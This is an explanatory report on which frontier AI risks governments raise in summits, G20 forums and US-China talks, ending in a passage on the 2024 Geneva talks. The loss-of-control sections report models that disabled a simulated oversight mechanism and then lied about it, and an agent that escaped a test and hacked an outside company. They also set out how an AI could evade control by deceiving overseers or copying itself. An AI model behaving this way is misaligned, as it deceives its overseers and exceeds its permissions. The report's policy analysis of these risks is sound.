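# Which risks from frontier AI governments raise in international talks

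## What counts as a systemic AI risk, and how it reaches an intergovernmental agenda

Since 2023, governments have met repeatedly to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Few companies can afford to develop frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the companies that pay it are mostly American and Chinese. Other governments therefore depend on choices that foreign firms and regulators make, which is one reason the subject has reached summits, finance ministers' meetings, United Nations bodies and direct talks between Washington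 and Beijing.

Officials in these meetings often speak of "systemic risk", a phrase with at least three current meanings that overlap less than one might expect. A central banker, a regulator in Brussels and a scientist advising a summit can all agree that systemic risk deserves attention while thinking of quite different events.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The oldest meaning of "systemic risk" comes from banking. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for guidance on which institutions and markets could damage the rest of the financial system. It was written by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors cross-border financial risks for the G20. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance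 of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is "caused by an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and could seriously damage the real economy.

An event must meet both parts of that definition. A fall in share prices that only makes people poorer does not count unless it also interrupts a service such as lending, and a disruption does not count if it leaves the wider economy unaffected. The shock can start anywhere, including outside finance. An institution matters more if it is large, if nobody else can quickly take over its role, and if its distress makes distress elsewhere more likely. The IMF, BIS and FSB staff declined to draw a sharp line, because in a weak economy even a fairly unimportant firm can set off a general loss of confidence.

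According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", spreading from a model into the products that other firms build on it. The bankers worry instead about risk spreading from one institution to the next.

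Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of models above a certain threshold of training computation are always to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave this rule-of-thumb threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model.

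Scientists use the term more narrowly in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. It divides the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is deliberate harm through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from an unreliable answer to loss of control. Systemic risks "result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI", and they build up from millions of ordinary uses, even without an attacker or a faulty machine. The 2026 edition covers only two of them, the effect on jobs and the erosion of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. The report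 notes in a footnote that the EU defines the term differently.

### One attack on a payment system, sorted three ways

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in software that several banks rely on to send payments. The gang breaks in, and for two days shops cannot take cards and employers cannot pay wages.

A central banker would call this systemic. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how an attack on several institutions at once could lead to payment disruptions, shortages of ready cash and forced sales of assets. Payment systems are a likely target for such an attack. A BIS bulletin of July 2026 lists them among "the most heavily targeted and most densely interconnected parts of the economy". If the gang had hit one small bank whose customers could easily pay some other way, the break-in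 would have been a crime but not a systemic event. The classification does not depend on whether AI was involved, so a botched software update with the same consequences would also be systemic.

Under the AI Act, whether the risk is systemic depends mainly on whether the danger comes from capabilities that only the most advanced models have, and very little on how long the outage lasts. If the danger comes from such capabilities, the model already carried a systemic risk when its developer released it, before any gang used it, and the developer had a duty to look for that risk. An attack using an old, weak model might have stopped payments for just as long without involving a systemic risk in the Act's sense.

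Bengio and colleagues would file the attack under malicious use. In their scheme it is not a systemic risk at all.

Suppose that, instead of the gang, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into the payment software during a test, without anyone asking it to. The banker and the regulator would reach the same verdicts as before, but the scientists would now classify the risk as a malfunction. Their typical example of a systemic risk is AI replacing a large share of clerical workers over five years. The banker would call that systemic only once unpaid loans began to stop banks from lending, and it is not among the four dangers in the EU's code.

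Even within the EU, "systemic risk" has more than one meaning. In July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), which has a section on exposures that financial firms share. A few weeks later the EU's AI Office began to enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Act's systemic-risk duties cover "risks of large-scale harm".

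From here on, systemic risk means the danger of harm that spreads through a system many people or states depend on, such as banking, power or software supply. This extends the term's meaning in banking to other systems. It suits the subject because one government has a stake in another's failures when both depend on the same system. Where the term has the AI Act's meaning or the scientists' meaning instead, it is labelled as theirs.

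The choice of definition affects diplomacy. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes that the new US-China dialogue on AI borrow the scientists' three groups. Xiao expects systemic risks, such as those to children's safety, employment and education, to be perhaps the "least politically sensitive" group. That is plausible under the scientists' definition, but the bankers' definition would include a foreign attack that halts payments, which is among the most sensitive subjects. Xiao also renames the first group "misuse by nonstate actors", meaning criminals, terrorists and others outside any government. Bengio and colleagues set no such limit, and they report that attackers with links to states already use AI in their operations. The narrower wording makes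 it easier to open talks because neither side has to discuss its own hackers, but it also excludes the risk those hackers pose.

### Loss of control

Governments often name "loss of control" as a danger but seldom define it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition excludes an AI system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off.

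Three conditions would all have to be met for an AI system to escape human control and do damage. The system must be able to evade control, for instance by deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other computers. It must also tend to use those abilities against its developers' or users' intentions, either because someone directs it to or because training gave it unintended goals. Finally, it must be deployed where it can do damage. An agent with permission to start transactions inside a payment system has opportunities to do damage that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

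Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Laboratory evidence supports a limited version of the worry. In experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a real loss of control.

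That judgement rested on evidence published before December 2025, and later events have called it into question. In July 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, also reports that tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute all led to unauthorised activity against outside systems. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes the July break-in as a real example, for European regulators, of what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Because people contained the agent, the break-in was not loss of control in the strict sense. Xiao notes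 that an open Chinese model helped them. The incident is good evidence of what agents can and will do, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone could stop a more capable one.

### How a risk gets onto an agenda

The host of a summit, or the G20's chair for the year, announces priorities and circulates a draft statement. Officials then negotiate over it for weeks or months, keeping disputed words in square brackets until one side gives way. Most of the text is settled before the leaders meet. A risk left out of the draft needs a determined sponsor to get in, and where a text requires everyone's consent, one firm objection can remove a risk that was included.

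Countries that host AI summits want different things from the same report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* opens with forewords by ministers from two such countries. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, writes about security, opportunity and growth, and mentions Britain's AI Security Institute. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, ties safety to inclusion and asks for fair access to data and computing power.

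The ministry in charge narrows the subject further. Finance ministers have authority over banks and payments, so they tend to discuss AI as a threat to those systems. A foreign ministry is more likely to ask whether the other side might mistake an accident for an attack. The two ministries can discuss the same software flaw under different names, or neither may raise it if each assumes the other is handling it.

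Once an item is in an agreed text, it tends to come back at later meetings. The 2009 guidance on systemic importance is an example. G20 leaders asked for it in their London communiqué of April 2009, FSB members answered a survey between April and July, staff finished the paper on 28 October, and finance ministers received it in time for their meeting on 7 and 8 November. The Bletchley summit gave AI safety a similar place on later agendas by commissioning a report that later summits would receive.

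A subject can also reach the agenda through standing bodies, which can raise it without waiting for a government to propose it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB). *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) raised the risks of frontier AI with the ministers at the end of August, ahead of their meetings.

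Talks between two governments have no neutral chair, and the side that arrives with a list of topics has an advantage. Xiao, an expert at a leading Chinese university, complained in September 2026 that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the AI dialogue, which left Washington to shape many of the proposed items.

### What a communiqué proves, and what a readout proves

A communiqué is a text that all parties to a meeting have agreed, while a readout is one government's own account, which the other side has not approved. The difference matters a great deal when working out what governments accept.

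Every party to a communiqué has the chance to strike out a sentence it cannot accept. If the text lists AI-enabled cyberattacks as a shared danger, each government has at least decided that it can defend those words at home. A readout is one government's account of a meeting. If it mentions that the government's delegation "raised concerns" about such attacks, it shows what that government wants its public and its allies to know, but not whether the other delegation agreed, objected or changed the subject.

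Neither document is a record of what was said in a meeting. Officials may have finished a communiqué before the meeting began, and they often settle a dispute by choosing wording that each side can interpret in its own way. Ministers can argue about a risk for an hour without the text mentioning it, so its absence from a communiqué is poor evidence that nobody raised it.

When governments can't agree on a text, the chair may publish a summary on their own authority. G20 finance ministers issued no communiqué in Bengaluru in February 2023, and a footnote to the Indian chair's summary recorded that Russia and China had not agreed to two paragraphs about the war in Ukraine. A chair's statement is better evidence than a readout when it records dissent that openly, but otherwise readers can't tell whose view they are reading.

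Governments can also agree to something without being legally bound by it. Most communiqués are political promises, and a government that breaks one damages its reputation. The AI Act is law, and it allows the European Commission to fine the developers of the most advanced models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, 2026).

### Official talks, unofficial talks and confidence-building

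Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1. Track 2 brings together scientists, former officials and other experts who speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 mixes the two, usually with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the idea of a second track in 1981, reasoning that people without government instructions can explore positions that a government could not risk being seen to consider. However, they cannot make commitments on a government's behalf.

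The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China, Western countries and elsewhere, belong to Track 2. Their London statement of April 2026, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites as an expert consensus, warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as designing pathogens is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. Xiao thinks experts have already worked through many of the technical questions in such meetings and that the remaining obstacles are mainly political. One practical obstacle is that researchers, who hold much of the knowledge that officials lack, worry that attending these meetings could make later travel or academic exchange harder.

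Unofficial talks often produce proposals for confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that lower the chance of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. The best-known examples date from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead.

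The case for similar steps on AI is that an accident could be mistaken for an attack. If an AI system issues a false warning, or an agent strays into another country's network, the affected government has little time to decide whether it is under attack. Xiao recommends starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of both countries. These contacts help only if someone answers and the caller is believable, and a government that had launched an attack would also say it was an accident. Xiao also suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, which would go further because they cover what a state does as well as what it tells the other side.

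The cases ahead differ in who takes part and in how far their texts commit anyone.

| Case | Forum | Members | Do its texts bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi | Governments the host invites, with companies and experts | No |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Meeting of officials | United States and China | No joint text |
| AI-enabled attacks on banks | G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, with the FSB | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | No |
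| Critical infrastructure and access to the strongest models | Talks between Washington and its allies | Varies | Joint statements do not; national export controls do |
| US-China AI dialogue, 2026 | Talks between the two governments | United States and China | No |
| Channel for AI incidents, 2026 | Line for communicating about incidents | United States and China | No; a political undertaking |
| United Nations | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN member states in the Dialogue | No |
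| Competing agendas | G20, APEC, BRICS and China's new AI organisation | China in all four; the United States in the G20 and APEC | Declarations do not; the new organisation's founding rules may bind states that join |

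## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. At the first, 28 countries signed a declaration warning of catastrophic harm. The declaration that 87 countries endorsed at the fourth does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

None of these declarations binds the states that endorsed it. The summits also did not cover military AI. A note to the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), restricts the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

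### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the first summit less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*, that release led Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher, to worry more and to expect machines to rival human intelligence sooner than they had thought. The British government focused the programme on frontier AI and limited attendance. *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cap at 100 people from 30 countries, mostly countries with more advanced AI.

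The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) distinguishes deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control", in which a system does something its makers never wanted. The signatories are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they add that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. They warn that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also covers, less prominently, the subjects that later hosts preferred, such as bias, privacy and help for developing countries.

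The United States, China and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Signing was easier because governments could endorse the declaration's alarming description of the risks without changing any of their rules. Signatories resolve to study the risks together and to write domestic policies "as appropriate", and they accept that national approaches may differ.

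The summit's more durable results came from Britain itself. The government told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain had also launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests and studies models, and pressed the leading developers to publish their safety policies.

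### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit. The Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects its documents. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement, whose pages on safety are the most technical from any of the summits.

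The ministers describe two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: giving "non-state actors" meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They omit cyberattacks and disinformation, which the Bletchley text includes. Xiao proposed the same focus on non-state actors in 2026 for talks between Washington and Beijing. In both cases, this focus is convenient for governments because none has to discuss its own laboratories. The ministers did, however, restate their duties under the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

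China signed neither text. The ministers' list also omitted Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, but included Mexico and New Zealand.

The ministers also agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, aiming to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. A threshold describes an ability that would be too dangerous without safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Developers test whether a model has the ability, and if it does, they must add safeguards that work or hold the model back.

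Sixteen companies made a similar promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, they promised to assess their frontier models for potential harms, to set the thresholds at which those harms become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed, although the Chinese government signed nothing. Each company was to publish its framework by the French summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline fell. The promise not to deploy is stronger than anything the governments accepted for themselves, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether its own models had crossed them.

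The leaders also started a network of safety institutes. They said in an annex to their declaration that the institutes might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build tests together. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported this as an agreement to launch an international network. According to the Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, members first met in San Francisco that November and met again in Paris during the next summit.

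### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the "AI Safety Summit" the "AI Action Summit". CSIS interprets "action" as the adoption of AI and says President Emmanuel Macron wanted to project optimism and opportunity. Participants came from more than 100 countries.

Macron had a commercial reason for this. The columnist Olson points out in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that he used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI and to promote French technology. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) also reports that a group of 20 companies, including startups, planned to invest €150 billion in Europe. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the summit a successful fundraiser and describes it as Macron's bid for a "third way" led by neither the United States nor China.

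His other theme was public-interest AI, or systems and data that serve the public whether or not anyone profits. The summit's founding members launched a platform for such projects, which Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* describes as a way to connect scattered public and private efforts. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the case for it in his speech, saying that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing countries have been left out.

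The joint statement follows these interests closely. In the version released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories want to avoid market concentration, learn how AI affects jobs, limit its energy use, and protect "information integrity", a broader term than disinformation. They do not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, but they do not propose thresholds or explain what happened to the ones ministers had promised nine months earlier.

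That omission angered people who worked on safety. Governments and companies had expected to draw red lines for AI in Paris, TVC News recalled. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accused it of boosterism. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Olson quotes, thought the summit should have turned the companies' voluntary commitments into requirements to test systems before release and share the results.

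Some of this criticism is unfair to the hosts. Jobs, energy and the concentration of power are serious subjects, and the ministers in Seoul had given energy only a few lines. France also covered safety in a separate "Trust in AI" track, where officials worked on the institutes, the scientific report and the company commitments. But ministers had agreed to complete a specific task for this meeting, and the statement does not mention it.

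#### The two refusals

Canada lists 58 states, including China and India, as signatories to the Paris summit statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons.

The American reasons for not signing the statement have to be inferred from a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". According to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, he also made clear that the United States was disinclined to cooperate with China. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggests that the new administration may have read the statement's calls for inclusive AI and respect for international frameworks as ideological bias. Olson attributes the refusal to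 anxiety about China, because the Chinese firm DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that rivalled ChatGPT. The statement itself regulates nothing, so Vance's complaint applies much better to European law, and to the direction he thought such summits were taking, than to the text he declined to sign.

A British government spokesperson said the statement offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions around national security". ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to the United States. Alex Norris, a British minister, denied this on television.

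A year later in New Delhi, the same British government endorsed a declaration with even less about security in it, and this time Washington endorsed it too. That makes it hard to believe that thin content was Britain's whole objection. It doesn't prove the suspicion, since a government may also sign to please a host it needs for other things.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first country in the Global South to host the series, and it wanted to discuss who gets to use AI. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says India "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development and practical applications. A country with few frontier developers has good reason to do this, because its most immediate risk is paying for systems that other countries control. Money also mattered, as it had in Paris, and Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes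 with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the financial boost at $200 billion.

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. It launches or welcomes several projects, such as a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources and a "Trusted AI Commons" that collects tools and tests for anyone to use. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

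Governments' language on risk had softened by the New Delhi summit. At Bletchley, they affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence seems to be based on the earlier one, with the references to risks and urgency removed. The same paragraph of the New Delhi text recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions.

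The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. It includes the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Iran and Israel. The Week had reported 88 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. Washington published no conclusive explanation for changing course after Paris, but the text put industry in the lead and didn't call for rules, which left Washington little to object to. The declaration names no next host, but Switzerland has offered to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

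The table sets the four summit texts beside the Paris Call, a declaration from November 2026 that is described further down.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons | As a risk in biotechnology | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | As "issues of control" | As evading oversight | No | No | Yes |
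| Disinformation | Yes | No | As "information integrity" | No | No |
| Jobs | In passing | As a question of skills | Yes | As a question of skills | No |
| Energy use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concentration of power | No | No | As market concentration | As unequal access | No |
| Endorsers | 28 countries, EU | 27 countries, EU | 58 states, EU, African Union Commission | 87 countries, EU, a UN fund | 6 countries, 10 companies; lists differ |
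| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Lists differ |

The United States and China have both signed the joint text at only two of the summits, Bletchley Park and New Delhi. The Bletchley text describes grave dangers and leaves each state to decide what to do about them, while the New Delhi text describes hardly any such dangers.

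### Did safety leave the agenda?

Safety was no longer on the summits' agenda by February 2026, if the agenda is what governments will sign together. The summits had commissioned a scientific report, and in Seoul the ministers looked forward to receiving the final version before the French summit. Bengio and colleagues delivered it in January 2025, but the Paris statement does not mention it. They delivered another edition in time for New Delhi, with a foreword by an Indian minister, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention that one either.

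The institutions survived, but they dropped the word "safety" from their names. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes still tested models and compared methods, the scientific report kept appearing, and companies kept publishing safety frameworks. Officials who wanted to do this work still could, but they had lost the attention of leaders, and with it any prospect of turning the companies' thresholds into common ones.

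The G7, a group of seven rich democracies with a much smaller and steadier membership than the summits, began the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. On 30 October, two days before Bletchley, its leaders published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that follow the code are expected to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. The leaders in Seoul endorsed the code, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, opened a system for companies to report how they apply it.

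In June 2025 the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada and issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", which dealt mainly with adoption. They set up a competition for uses of AI in government, promised small firms a roadmap for adopting AI, and discussed the energy it would need. Donald Trump's return to the White House can't fully explain the G7's focus on adoption, because Canada chaired the meeting and France had already taken the same approach in Paris.

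A year later, AI risks were returning to international talks. On 17 June 2026, leaders met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) treats the November meeting in Paris as the continuation of those contacts. The G7's finance ministers were meanwhile working on how to deal with AI-enabled attacks on banks. Between the two meetings, AI agents carried out a series of break-ins over the summer. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* cites such attacks on businesses and governments as a reason leaders had become more concerned.

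### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 people at the Élysée Palace and by video. Among them were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Macron, who had earlier renamed the safety summit, now wrote of "real risks to our collective security". Governments and companies jointly signed the resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

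They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for cyber misuse, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. Governments are to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting a model down, including during training or while it is used only inside the company.

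The wording is weaker on more difficult subjects. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip the safeguards from models whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. The signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing news of serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

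The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil-society groups, and Stanciuc gives the same count of countries and companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out one company, Sakana AI. All three added countries had taken part in the meeting, so the Dutch may have counted participants as signatories, or the three may have signed late, since the text was open to new endorsements. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an endorser. The evidence that Britain signed is weaker, because 10 Downing Street's readout,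 *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes the prime minister's part in the call but does not mention a signature. The wording of the declaration also varies, with the French and Dutch versions listing "verification", or checking that others keep their word, as an urgent task that the Canadian version omits.

The United States didn't sign, although Bessent took part. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either, though both companies had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. At the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, backed more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

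CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" because "it hasn't worked before."

Macron defended the declaration by saying he had secured commitments "from everyone" on evaluation, alerts and accountability, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The French presidency added that such a declaration had never before included commitments from AI companies. This is true only of texts that companies and governments sign together, because sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul. Neither point answers the objection about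 who will check the commitments.

A better defence is that the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They have something to comply with in the EU, where the AI Act already carries fines, but the commitment has no effect in a country without such standards.

The Paris Call is broader than the Seoul commitments but weaker on one very important point. In 2024 companies committed not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below a threshold, whereas the 2026 text requires them to be able to switch a model off but does not specify when they must do so. The new text covers more of what companies do internally before release. If the public repository is created, outsiders could also compare different developers' test results, which the Seoul commitments did not make possible.

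On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes to settle a "Manchester Compact" on these points while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. When Burnham raised the idea at the United Nations in September, Stan (2026) noted in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects global AI rules. According to a Politico report, relayed in Greek in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Britain is expected to begin with private talks and avoid any substantial move when it takes over the chair in Miami in December. One official told Politico that the approach would have to resemble a "coalition of the willing".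 The Paris Call is already such a coalition, but it does not include the two countries where companies build most frontier models.

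## The 2024 Geneva talks and human control of nuclear and military decisions

The AI summits left out military uses, so governments discussed those in direct talks between the United States and China, in a separate series of summits on military AI, and at the United Nations. The US and Chinese governments have both published the same sentence, from November 2024, about keeping people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 a US cabinet member announced a much broader understanding about major military actions, but neither government has published a text of it.

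### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs (2024), which translated the Chinese readout, lists officials with him from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

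The two governments issued separate readouts that overlap very little. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China). It gave no examples, but before the meeting an American official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing was deploying AI across civilian, military and security fields in ways that undermined American and allied security. "Misuse" therefore included actions by the Chinese state. A week later in Seoul, ministers wrote about non-state actors instead, in a statement that China did not sign.

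The Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. The main restrictions were export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had been tightening since October 2022. The delegation also wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI. According to the Chinese account, the two sides agreed only that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and that they would carry out what their presidents had decided at Woodside.

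Several analysts have since blamed the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same account. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the whole channel, including the American side, as run by generalists, with technical expertise "sorely lacking".

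The published delegation lists don't quite fit any of these accounts. China did send officials from its science and industry ministries, and both officials who led the American delegation worked on policy. The readouts are better evidence that the two sides came to discuss different things. Sending more engineers would not have fixed that, because China's complaint was about trade policy and the Americans did not intend to trade chips for safety promises.

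It is also unclear how far the talks covered weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks focused on military applications, while Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that they were not thought to have dealt with nuclear decisions. Both could be right, since the talks could have focused on other military applications.

#### Why there was no second round

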